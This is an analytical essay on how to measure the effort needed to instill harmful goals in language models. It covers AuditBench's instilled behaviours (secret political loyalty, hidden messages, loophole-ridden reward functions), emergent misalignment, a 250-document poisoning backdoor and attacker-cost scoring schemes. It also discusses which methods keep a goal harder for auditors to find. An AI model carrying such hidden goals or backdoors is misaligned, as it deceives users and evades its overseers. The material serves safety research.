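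A little training can sometimes overcome a low starting rate. Bhardwaj and Poria needed only 100 examples to remove most of ChatGPT's refusals. This corresponds to a very large k in the formula, probably because the model already had the ability to answer.

Two recent results show how much the starting model can affect a measurement. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activations on individual alignment questions before harmful fine-tuning to successfully predict its scores on those questions afterwards. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about *AuditBench* behaviours they had never learned. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to caring strongly about animal welfare on 8 of 40 questions, while two Qwen models did so on none and one. If a study used confessions as its measure, Llama would score higher than the Qwen models before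 any of them were trained on the goal, although confessing to a behaviour is different from having it.

### Fourteen behaviours and one recipe

*AuditBench* comes closest to a natural experiment on harm because it instilled all fourteen behaviours in the same model with the same recipe. Some are fairly mild, such as flattering users or becoming steadily more peppy. Others are more serious, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests, hiding messages in synthetic data, or writing reward functions with loopholes that a model could exploit.

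Sheshadri and colleagues tested the strength of each behaviour in 50 scenarios, measuring the share of responses that scored at least 5 on a ten-point scale. All 56 trained models showed their behaviour more often than the untrained Llama did on the same test, whether the behaviour was mild or serious. This is good evidence against a large barrier to instilling harmful goals, at least for subtle harms of this kind.

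The experiment can't rule out a smaller difference, because every behaviour got the same amount of data, which may have been far more than some needed.

Differences in strength don't show whether harmful and harmless goals take the same effort to instill, either. With 50 scenarios, a measured rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. Each behaviour also had its own scenarios, and one set may have been easier, so a rate of 80% for both flattery and the loyalty wouldn't necessarily mean they were equally strong.

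The goals differ in breadth as well as harm. Flattery and self-promotion appear in nearly every response, while the loyalty and the hidden messages appear only in particular situations. If the loyalty turned out weaker than the flattery, this could be because the model had to learn when to show loyalty.

The starting model's harmlessness training may not have made the serious behaviours much harder to instill. Such training mostly teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and writing a policy analysis that leans slightly towards Russia doesn't require the model to accept one. A goal that required the model to help with violence would be a stronger test. *AuditBench* also gives little evidence on whether harmful goals do more damage to the rest of the model, because its detailed check for side effects covered three of the milder behaviours. The models trained to have those three behaviours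 kept 95.4% of the original model's performance at following instructions.

The recipe looks less uniform under a stricter threshold. Kane and colleagues screened 13 *AuditBench* models based on Qwen3-14B against preregistered criteria. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to exceed the original Qwen by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. A model could fail because training had instilled the behaviour weakly, which suggests that the behaviour takes more effort, or because the original Qwen already showed it often, which suggests that it takes less.

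### Emergent misalignment

Some of the best-known evidence that making a model harmful takes little effort comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 in a model they had fine-tuned on insecure code, as the forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* recounts. Experts asked beforehand did not predict it, which is a reason to distrust intuitions about which goals are hard to instill.

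*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, examines why the bad behaviour spreads. A model trained on harmful advice about one subject, for example, could learn to give bad advice only on that subject, or it could become malicious in general. Ordinary training tends to produce the general solution. The researchers obtained the narrow one by adding a KL divergence penalty, which discourages changes to the model's other answers. The general solution had a lower training loss, so it fitted even the narrow data better, and it was more robust to perturbation. The paper calls these advantages efficiency and stability.

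Both ideas could be developed into measures of cost. If Δ is the change that training makes to the weights and L(Δ) is the loss that results, one possible version is:

efficiency cost = the smallest size of Δ for which L(Δ) ≤ a chosen loss

fragility = the average rise in L when random noise of a fixed size is added to Δ

The efficiency cost, like C(S), is the least effort that reaches a threshold, but it measures effort as the distance the weights have to move. It doesn't depend on hardware, prices or how often the data repeats. It would be comparable only between goals instilled in the same model with the same kind of adapter, which a fair test requires anyway. It also leaves out the work of finding the right change, which can be hard even when the change is small.

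Fragility is closer to a measure of the effort needed to maintain a goal, because a goal that noise easily destroys may need reinforcing after every later round of training. But later training is not random noise, and a test with random noise might not have predicted that about 100 well-chosen examples would undo most of one backdoor that Souly and colleagues had planted.

These results show that general malice was easier to learn than malice about one subject. Because both solutions are harmful, the results don't show that harmful goals take less effort than harmless ones. A fair comparison would also need a benign version of the experiment, in which researchers train a model on unusually careful code or honest advice about one subject and measure how far the improvement spreads.

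The effort required to instill a goal may depend less on how many situations the goal covers than on whether the model already has a concept that covers them. General malice is broad, but it is a familiar pattern in human writing, and the ICLR paper finds that it influences how the model handles pretraining text more than the narrow version does. Loyalty to one politician and nobody like him is not a familiar pattern in the same way. These results complicate the idea that broader goals take more effort, which the comparison between the loyalty and the backdoor seemed to support.

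Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset, looking for a solution that left the model better behaved in general. None of their successful runs achieved this with a similar or lower training loss, which fits the claim that general misalignment is the easy solution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect, but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data.

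In the same experiments, the good and bad examples initially differed in length, which distorted the comparison between the two directions. A small number of good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, which would have meant that good behaviour took far less effort than bad, but the difference in length largely explained this result. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and then aligned again, over and over.

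### Text about good and bad AI

Tice and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 2,671 questions that each give an AI a choice between an aligned and a misaligned option. For each question, language models generated an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI picks the aligned option and 2,780 in which it picks the misaligned one. They added the same amount of text in the aligned and misaligned cases, with 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, a later stage that uses higher-quality data.

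In those runs, the documents about good AI had a much larger effect. The team then tried adding only 500 million tokens, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage at the end. The table shows how often the models picked the misaligned option. The last two columns are for models that had also been through post-training and were given only instructions on how to answer.

| When the documents were added | Base model, good AI | Base model, bad AI | Assistant, good AI | Assistant, bad AI |
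|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added documents | 44.7% | 44.7% | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| Throughout (5.5 billion tokens) | 9.2% | 50.8% | 13.2% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only (0.5 billion) | 6.0% | 67.2% | 24.2% | 44.6% |
| At the very end (0.5 billion) | 0.9% | 73.5% | 15.2% | 45.7% |

Adding the documents about bad AI at the end of training raised the base model's rate of bad behaviour by 29 points, compared with 6 points when they were spread throughout, even though it took only a tenth as much text. They also began to affect questions that had no matching documents, where the rate rose from 40% to 68%. The claim that bad behaviour is much harder to instill this way therefore depends heavily on when the text is added.

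The base model still moved further towards good behaviour in every case. This difference remains when the shifts are measured in log-odds, so the model's unequal starting distances from 0% and 100% don't explain it. Documents about good AI shifted the log-odds more than eight times as far as documents about bad AI when spread throughout training, and nearly four times as far when added at the end.

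Earlier training may be part of the explanation. Ordinary web text already contains a lot about dangerous AI, and when Tice and colleagues filtered out most discussion of AI, the base model's misalignment rate fell from 45% to 31%. The unfiltered model had already been trained on such text, so adding more documents about bad AI may have had little effect. Adding those documents to the filtered data could test this, but the published misalignment rates for filtered models cover only the addition of documents about good AI.

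After post-training, the comparison is less clear because it depends on the prompt. Among the models with documents added in midtraining, the good text lowered the rate by 10.7 points and the bad text raised it by 9.7, a nearly equal change. When a sentence in the prompt told the same models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the changes were 19.7 and 8.8 points, so the good text had about twice the effect of the bad text.

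Surprisingly, the assistant whose training included documents about bad AI throughout picked the misaligned option less often than the assistant with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, trying to instill a harmful goal could move the finished model away from that goal.

The experiment ran each condition only once. Its test consists of choices between two options, so a rate of 50% may reflect guessing rather than a preference. Tice and colleagues also say that someone who wanted a misaligned model could get one in simpler ways. Their results compare two directions of one method and don't measure the least effort needed for each goal.

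### Are the costs roughly equal?

Harmful and harmless goals may take equal effort to instill, because training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error on whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Any difference in effort would have to come from the model's earlier training, the data or the test. This view fits *AuditBench*, where one recipe worked for both mild and serious behaviours, and the repeated reversals in *An Emergent Mirage*.

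Post-training also reduced both kinds of change in the experiments of Tice and colleagues. For documents added at the very end, 38% of the harmful shift and 45% of the good shift remained. For documents added in midtraining, 43% of the harmful shift and 28% of the good shift remained. However, the safety examples in that post-training dealt mainly with misuse, while the questions covered power-seeking and deception. Post-training that targeted those behaviours might have removed much more of the harmful shift.

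Harmful and harmless goals may take different amounts of effort to instill because no model starts blank. Models learn from human writing, which covers some motives far more than others, and developers then train them towards harmlessness. The efficiency of general misalignment suggests that this earlier training can make a harmful disposition easy to learn, while the results for base models suggest that it can make good behaviour easier to learn. A head start in one test also does not guarantee protection in another. Tice and colleagues found that the text they added about good AI did not prevent emergent misalignment.

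The second argument seems stronger in practice, since every real attempt starts from some particular model. But it doesn't support a general rule that harmful goals take more or less effort than harmless ones. The evidence varies by model, method and goal.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would use pairs of goals that differ only in who benefits. For example, when a model answers questions about fictional banks, one goal could be to steer users towards the account with the lowest fees, and the other to steer them towards the account with the highest. The situations, kind of action and length of answers would be the same for both goals. Using fictional banks would prevent interference from text about real companies.

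The experiment would also need control pairs of two equally harmless goals, such as favouring one or the other of two banks with identical accounts. Even harmless goals probably differ somewhat in the effort they need, so a gap between harmful and harmless goals would suggest that harmfulness affects the effort only if it were larger than the usual gap within the control pairs.

Each goal would go into two starting models that had the same chat training, one with safety examples and one without. Researchers would train on six dataset sizes with five random seeds each, find the smallest size at which four runs in five pass a fixed threshold, and calculate for each pair:

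R = C(harmful goal) / C(harmless goal)

- If R is about 1 in both starting models, and varies no more than it does in the control pairs, the costs are equal for goals of this kind.
- If R is above 1 only in the model with safety training, the developer's training makes the harmful goal harder to instill.
- If R is above 1 in both, the cause lies in pretraining or in the goals themselves.
- If R is below 1, harmful goals really do take less effort.

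With ten harmful-harmless pairs and ten control pairs, this would take 2,400 training runs. For a model with 8 billion parameters and at most 6,000 conversations per run, GPU time would cost about $700 at $2.50 an hour. Creating the two starting models would add roughly $800. Grading would cost nearly $9,000 at the $3.70 per model that Nutter and colleagues paid. Writing matched training data for 40 goals would probably be the hardest part, because any difference in quality between the harmful and harmless sets would affect R.

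## Should the cost be one number or several?

An experiment like that one can measure effort by the number of conversations alone because it holds everything else fixed. Published studies hold very little fixed, so comparing them requires either a single unit for every kind of effort or a list of separate figures. Bits of information, money, or points on a composite scale might serve as the single unit.

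### Information

Training on 250 documents, training an adapter and writing a clever prompt are all ways to change how a model behaves, but they seem to have no unit in common. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose one. They treat each method as a computer program that can use the model's weights, and measure the length of the program in bits. The task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score:

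C(T, d | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on task T, using θ, ≥ d }

Here T is the task, d the score and θ the model's weights. The formula has the same form as C(S), the least effort needed to reach a success threshold, and measures effort by program length. A program that solves word problems would have to contain a knowledge of English if it had no access to a model, but with access it only has to contain what the model lacks.

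Nobody can compute this quantity exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can determine which of those would ever finish running. Any working program still sets an upper limit, so researchers can search for short programs and report the shortest they find, though a shorter one may exist.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote three kinds of program. The first contains training examples and trains the model on them before answering. The second contains the finished weights of a LoRA adapter, usually at 16 bits each, and the third contains a prompt. The researchers compress all text with the model itself, so a token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. The Python language and its libraries don't count towards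 a program's length.

The programs were surprisingly short. Three pretrained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters started with scores between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. The last few points can take far more information. The smallest model needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score.

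Post-training by the developer cut these lengths sharply. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score and 3.1 megabytes to reach its best instruction-following score. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved either score. However, the post-training data included the training data for both tasks, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say could partly explain the drop.

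Of the three kinds of program, prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest. Measuring all three in bits also shows when a method stores its result wastefully. Earlier researchers had compressed the effect of fine-tuning to about one bit per model weight. For a model with 3 billion weights, that is 3 billion bits, about 100 times the size of the largest dataset Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained on.

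The same thing would happen with the *AuditBench* model that cares strongly about animal welfare. These are rough estimates of three ways to store that behaviour:

| What the program contains | Approximate size | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter weights | 1.4 gigabytes | 1% as many weights as the 70-billion-parameter model, 16 bits each |
| Training documents | 3.4 megabytes | 13.63 million tokens, compressed to 2 bits each |
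| A prompt describing the behaviour | under 1 kilobyte | a sentence or two, plus a short script |

If all three produced the behaviour equally well, each size would be an upper limit on the complexity of the same task, so only the smallest would matter.

#### What the 250 documents contain

The gibberish backdoor shows how far a count of examples can be from the information a behaviour needs. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used contain an average of 650 random tokens each. They drew these tokens from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so each one takes log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits:

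250 × 650 × 17.6 ≈ 2.9 million bits ≈ 360 kilobytes

Compression can't reduce the information in a random sequence, because nothing in the sequence helps to predict what comes next. By this measure, teaching a model to produce gibberish took more than twice as much information as raising the 32-billion-parameter model's mathematics score to 78.4%.

Yet the rule the model learns from the documents, to write random tokens if the trigger appears, fits in a few lines of code. Any other random tokens would work as well, and a short script could generate them from a single starting number. Nearly all of the 360 kilobytes is therefore irrelevant to the behaviour.

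The attacker still needs the 250 documents, because ordinary training can't install a rule directly. It makes small adjustments to the weights, and even a simple pattern may have to appear many times before they add up. The number of examples this takes is what matters to someone who can only supply text, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is complicated.

#### What program length misses

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, which included trying many settings for every method. In *Pick Your Poison*, four well-chosen examples gave a much better result than four typical ones, but finding them took 1,500 attempts. The two sets would have about the same length, so length would not reflect the extra search.

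Program length doesn't reflect running time either, since a short program can specify weeks of training. Levin complexity, a standard variant, adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time, but a run of 10²² operations would add only 73 bits.

Prompts are an even bigger difficulty. An instruction to favour a certain politician is a very short program, so a model that follows instructions would have a low task complexity for that goal. But the goal disappears when someone deletes the instruction. A wrapper (ordinary software that checks a user's message and sometimes changes the model's answer) could produce a backdoor without involving the model. Adding an instruction or a wrapper doesn't count as instilling a goal, because it doesn't train the model.

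A stricter definition could require the program to produce a changed model and then stop, so that the new weights have to show the behaviour without a prompt or wrapper. This might not raise the complexity much, because a program could contain a short description of the goal, have the model write its own training examples, and train on them. That program would be only a little longer than the prompt but would take far more computation. Specifying a goal may take little information, with most of the effort going into other things, such as computation.

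A single score can also be high when the model lacks the goal. If only one test conversation in ten calls for a secret loyalty, an ordinary model that never shows it scores 90%, so strength and selectivity need separate thresholds.

The choice of programming language matters for a very short program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that changing the language adds at most a constant to the complexity, which is negligible for a program of many megabytes. But their scripts alone take 2,080 to 8,376 bits, so much of a 4,358-bit program is code. A difference of a few hundred bits between two goals could come from how someone wrote the script.

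#### Could a goal fit in 50 parameters?

In a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested that pointing a model at a goal it already represents might take about 50 additional parameters. Choosing one of n concepts takes log₂ n bits, so 50 parameters, at one bit each, are enough to choose among 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) concepts.

The estimate depends on the strong assumptions that the model already represents the goal as a single concept and that it has a general mechanism for pursuing a concept, so that changing the goal only means changing which concept the mechanism points to. Nobody has shown that current language models work this way, and the secret loyalty trained without refusal examples gives some reason for doubt, because it looked more like a habit than a goal.

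Specifying which parameters to change also takes information. If the 50 parameters could be anywhere in a model with 7 billion, identifying them would take about 1,400 bits, far more than the 50 bits of the pointer itself, though the total would still be tiny. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, whose title suggests that training very few parameters can have a large effect.

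Carlsmith's estimate suggests why a broad goal might take less information than a narrow one. "Help this politician" may be close to a single concept in a capable model, while "Encourage extreme acts that help him, but only with users who already hold certain views" needs several concepts and a rule for combining them. Carlsmith was asking which goals training might favour because they are simple to represent, and an attacker couldn't use his estimate to find the right parameters.

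Information is therefore useful for estimating how much of a behaviour the model already contains, but it is a poor measure of the effort needed to instill that behaviour.

### Money

People already use money to compare unlike things, so it is the obvious candidate for a common unit. In principle, a study could add up everything it used:

total = GPU-hours × price + person-hours × wage + cost of data + cost of access

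A single dollar total depends heavily on whose prices are used. Training the animal-welfare adapter took about $8 of GPU time by the lower estimate. Suppose someone also spent 40 hours preparing the data and checking the model. The total is $4,008 at a wage of $100 an hour, $608 at $15 an hour, and $8 for a hobbyist who puts no price on spare time. The highest total is about 500 times the lowest for the same work.

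Some inputs have no market price. A person can't look up what it costs to become a trusted employee of an AI developer, and many of those who could become one wouldn't at any price. An economist could price the legal risk, but only by multiplying the chance of conviction by an arbitrary sum of money.

A total in dollars also doesn't show who paid, which could be a developer whose pretraining run includes the poisoned data or an earlier team that released its method.

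For some decisions, money is still the right unit. A criminal who hopes to gain G, and succeeds with probability p, has a financial reason to try only if the attempt costs less than p × G. A safety team that buys all its computing and labour can also budget in dollars. But a total in dollars would be of little use to a government that has plenty of money but few people with the right skills, or to a student who has free access to a university's GPUs and is short only of time.

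### Composite scores

Security evaluators have long faced a similar problem in judging how capable an attacker must be to break a product. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems, they calculate this "attack potential" by adding points for five factors.

The points in the table's second column come from ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the standard that describes the method. The other columns apply them to two invented attacks on an AI developer.

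| Factor | Points | Insider | Patient outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 0 (one day) | 15 (five months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman), 3 (proficient), 6 (expert), 8 (several kinds of expert) | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public), 3 (restricted), 7 (sensitive), 11 (critical) | 11 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access), 1 (easy), 4 (moderate), 10 (difficult) | 1 | 0 |
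| Equipment | 0 (standard), 4 (specialised), 7 (bespoke), 9 (several bespoke kinds) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 15 |

A total of up to 9 points is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and anything above that Beyond High. Both invented attacks are Moderate.

The method is useful because it includes factors that have no price, makes evaluators record their reasons, and gives a buyer a simple answer. Evaluators also count the time needed to find a weakness and work out how to exploit it, as well as the time needed to carry out the attack. A backdoor study that followed this rule would have to report more than the final training run.

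But a defender can't tell from the shared total of 15 which defenses would work against each attacker. Checks on employees might stop the insider but would do nothing about the outsider. A limit on repeated attempts might stop the outsider but not the insider, who needs only a day.

Adding points also assumes that attackers can exchange one factor for another at a fixed rate. On this scale, requiring an expert instead of a layman adds six points, the same as extending an attack from one week to two months. ISO/IEC says that the factors can substitute for each other to varying degrees, but that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology.

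Smartcard evaluators do use different values. According to *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, the smartcard method scores identifying an attack and exploiting it separately. Spending more than four months earns 6 points for identification and 10 for exploitation. In the general method, five months earns 15 points however the attacker divides the time between the two.

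Scoring the two parts separately is a good idea for instilled goals too, because the split resembles the one between the effort to develop a method and the effort to run it. A method that takes an expert a year to invent and a beginner an afternoon to repeat should not get the same rating as one that takes an expert a year every time. GlobalPlatform similarly says that when each device has its own secret key, breaking one device isn't catastrophic, but finding an easy way to repeat the attack on the others is.

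The current edition is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), which replaced the 2022 text in May 2026. Its foreword lists updated terminology and evaluation tasks among the main changes and doesn't mention new point values. The annex on vulnerability assessment, which set out the scoring method in the 2022 edition, used to offer guidance and now sets requirements. This change makes the method more official but doesn't provide a better justification for the weights.

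ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG 3 Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2026) describes work on a table of attack potential for image recognition systems based on deep learning, such as those used for face recognition and autonomous driving. The table would not cover language models.

Existing research on instilled goals rarely includes enough information to use a table like this. For example, Lamerton and Roger instilled a secret loyalty in public models and had unlimited access to the weights, so knowledge and opportunity score zero. Their expertise might score 3 or 6, and their equipment 0 or 4. There is no record of how long the whole project took, so time could score anything from 0 to 19. The total is therefore between 3 and 29, which ranges from Basic to Beyond High.

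The standard itself does not always add up the scores. If the attacker has no adequate window of opportunity, the attack counts as impossible, whatever the other scores. The writer of a security requirement may also specify a profile, with a separate level for each factor, instead of one overall rating, for example by assuming expert attackers with specialised equipment.

### A reporting card

A profile lists the figures separately so that readers can decide how much each matters. From the same study, a developer screening training data can look at the number of poisoned documents, an official worried about small groups can look at skill and money, and an auditor can look at detectability. Most of the figures come from records that a team could keep anyway, so the extra work is small if the team starts keeping them early.

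The card below was made for this reference, based on what the earlier comparisons needed, and is not an established standard. It describes one configuration from Souly and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the published numbers, and a blank marks one that the description of this experiment doesn't give.

| Item | Entry |
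|---|---|
| **The claim** | |
| Behaviour | gibberish after a trigger phrase |
| Model and earlier training | 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch |
| Access needed | ability to place documents in the pretraining data |
| **Effort** | |
| Unique examples of the behaviour | 250 documents |
| Tokens in those examples | 420,000 |
| Counterexamples | none |
| Ordinary data | about 260 billion tokens |
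| Largest amount that failed | 100 documents |
| Computation for the whole run | 2.0 × 10²² FLOP* |
| Computation for the poisoned tokens | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP* |
| Who pays for the computation | the developer, in a real attack |
| Money spent | |
| People's time and skill | |
| Successful runs | 3 of 3 |
| Runs in the whole study's main experiment | 72 |
| Preliminary and abandoned runs | |
| **Result** | |
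| Success threshold | perplexity rises by more than 50 |
| Level reached | a rise of more than 200 |
| Behaviour without the trigger | text stays coherent |
| Behaviour with a similar phrase | |
| General ability kept | |
| Survival under later training | |
| Chance that a stated audit finds it | |
| That audit's false-alarm rate | |

The top half of the card is nearly full and makes the study's main finding easy to see. The only blanks there that an outsider could never fill in are people's time and abandoned runs. The lower half has more gaps. Souly and colleagues tested similar phrases and later training on clean data for other backdoors, including one that switches from English to German, but those results may not apply to the gibberish backdoor.

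An empty row for detection shows readers a gap they might overlook if they saw only "250 documents." Blanks shouldn't count against a study that had a different purpose. Souly and colleagues wanted to learn whether the number of documents grows with the size of the model, which they could answer without measuring person-hours.

For an actual goal, the card would also need rows for how far the test situations differ from the training data and whether the model pursues the goal by new means. A study that measured the effort needed to reach each level could attach the full curve in place of the single level reached.

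Journalists and officials will still want one figure even if the card is long, and if researchers don't choose it, someone who knows less about the study probably will. A team could therefore put one figure in its summary, as long as the same sentence gives the conditions that affect it most. For the gibberish backdoor, this might read: "250 documents, for someone able to place them in the pretraining data of a model with up to 13 billion parameters."

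### When is one profile cheaper than another?

A list of figures can still produce a clear ranking. Profile A is cheaper than profile B if all of these are true:

- both aim at the same behaviour in the same model, measured by the same tests
- A requires no more access than B
- A uses no more of any kind of effort than B
- A's result is at least as good in strength, selectivity, retained ability and detectability
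- A is better on at least one of these points

Vergara-Browne and colleagues apply the same rule to program length and accuracy. They discard any program when another is at least as short and at least as accurate. The remaining programs form a Pareto curve, so nobody has to decide how many bits of program length a percentage point of accuracy is worth.

In this invented example, three methods instill the same goal in the same model, with equal access:

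| Method | Conversations | GPU-hours | Person-hours | Success rate | Found by the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2,000 | 4 | 30 | 80% | 40% |
| Q | 5,000 | 10 | 45 | 75% | 45% |
| R | 300 | 90 | 20 | 80% | 40% |

Method P is preferable to Q for everyone because it takes less of each kind of effort and gives a better result. P and R can't be ranked this way, because R needs fewer conversations and less of people's time than P but far more computation.

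A particular person can still choose between P and R by using their own prices. Suppose that a GPU-hour costs $2.50, the conversations cost nothing beyond the hours already counted, and an hour of work is worth w dollars:

cost of P = 30w + 10

cost of R = 20w + 225

R is cheaper if w, the value of an hour of work, is more than $21.50. A company that pays its engineers $100 an hour should therefore choose R, and a student who values an hour at $10 should choose P. If a study published only its own total in dollars, one of them could make the wrong choice.

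The real figures from *AuditBench* are almost enough to rank the two training methods. Demonstrations took fewer examples and less computation than synthetic documents, and produced models that were harder to audit with the best tools. They would therefore take less effort for someone who wants the goal to stay hidden, provided that the behaviour was at least as strong and the demonstrations took no more human work to prepare. The ranking would apply only to the training runs the team carried out, because a smaller set of documents might have worked just as well.

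That uncertainty affects many comparisons, since most published figures are upper limits. One method definitely needs fewer examples than another only if its upper limit is below the other's lower limit. For the gibberish backdoor, the minimum is between 100 and 250 documents, so a second method that succeeded with 200 might need more or fewer than the backdoor does. If the second method had instead failed with 300, and no larger number had been tried, its minimum would be unknown but probably above 250, assuming that more examples don't make success less likely.

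Missing figures limit rankings in the same way. If neither study reports people's time, readers can say that one used less data and less computation, but not that it took less effort overall. Sometimes a rough upper limit is enough. A team that finished within a month of receiving its data spent at most a month of each member's time, even if nobody kept a log.

Cards with many measures also rarely allow a complete ranking, because one profile is less likely to be better than another on all of them. If two profiles had an even chance of being better on each of k independent measures, the chance that one of them would be better on all k would be 2^(1−k), which is 50% for two measures and about 3% for six. Real measures tend to rise and fall together, as tokens and computation do, so the true chance is higher, but in many pairs neither profile will be better on every measure.

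Good experimental design can reduce the problem. If two teams agree in advance on the model, the behaviour, the success threshold and the audit, they only have to compare the resources they used. They can also agree to ignore small differences, such as a few dollars of GPU time in a project that took months of work. A benchmark could go further and fix everything except the number of examples, so that this single number could rank its entries fairly.
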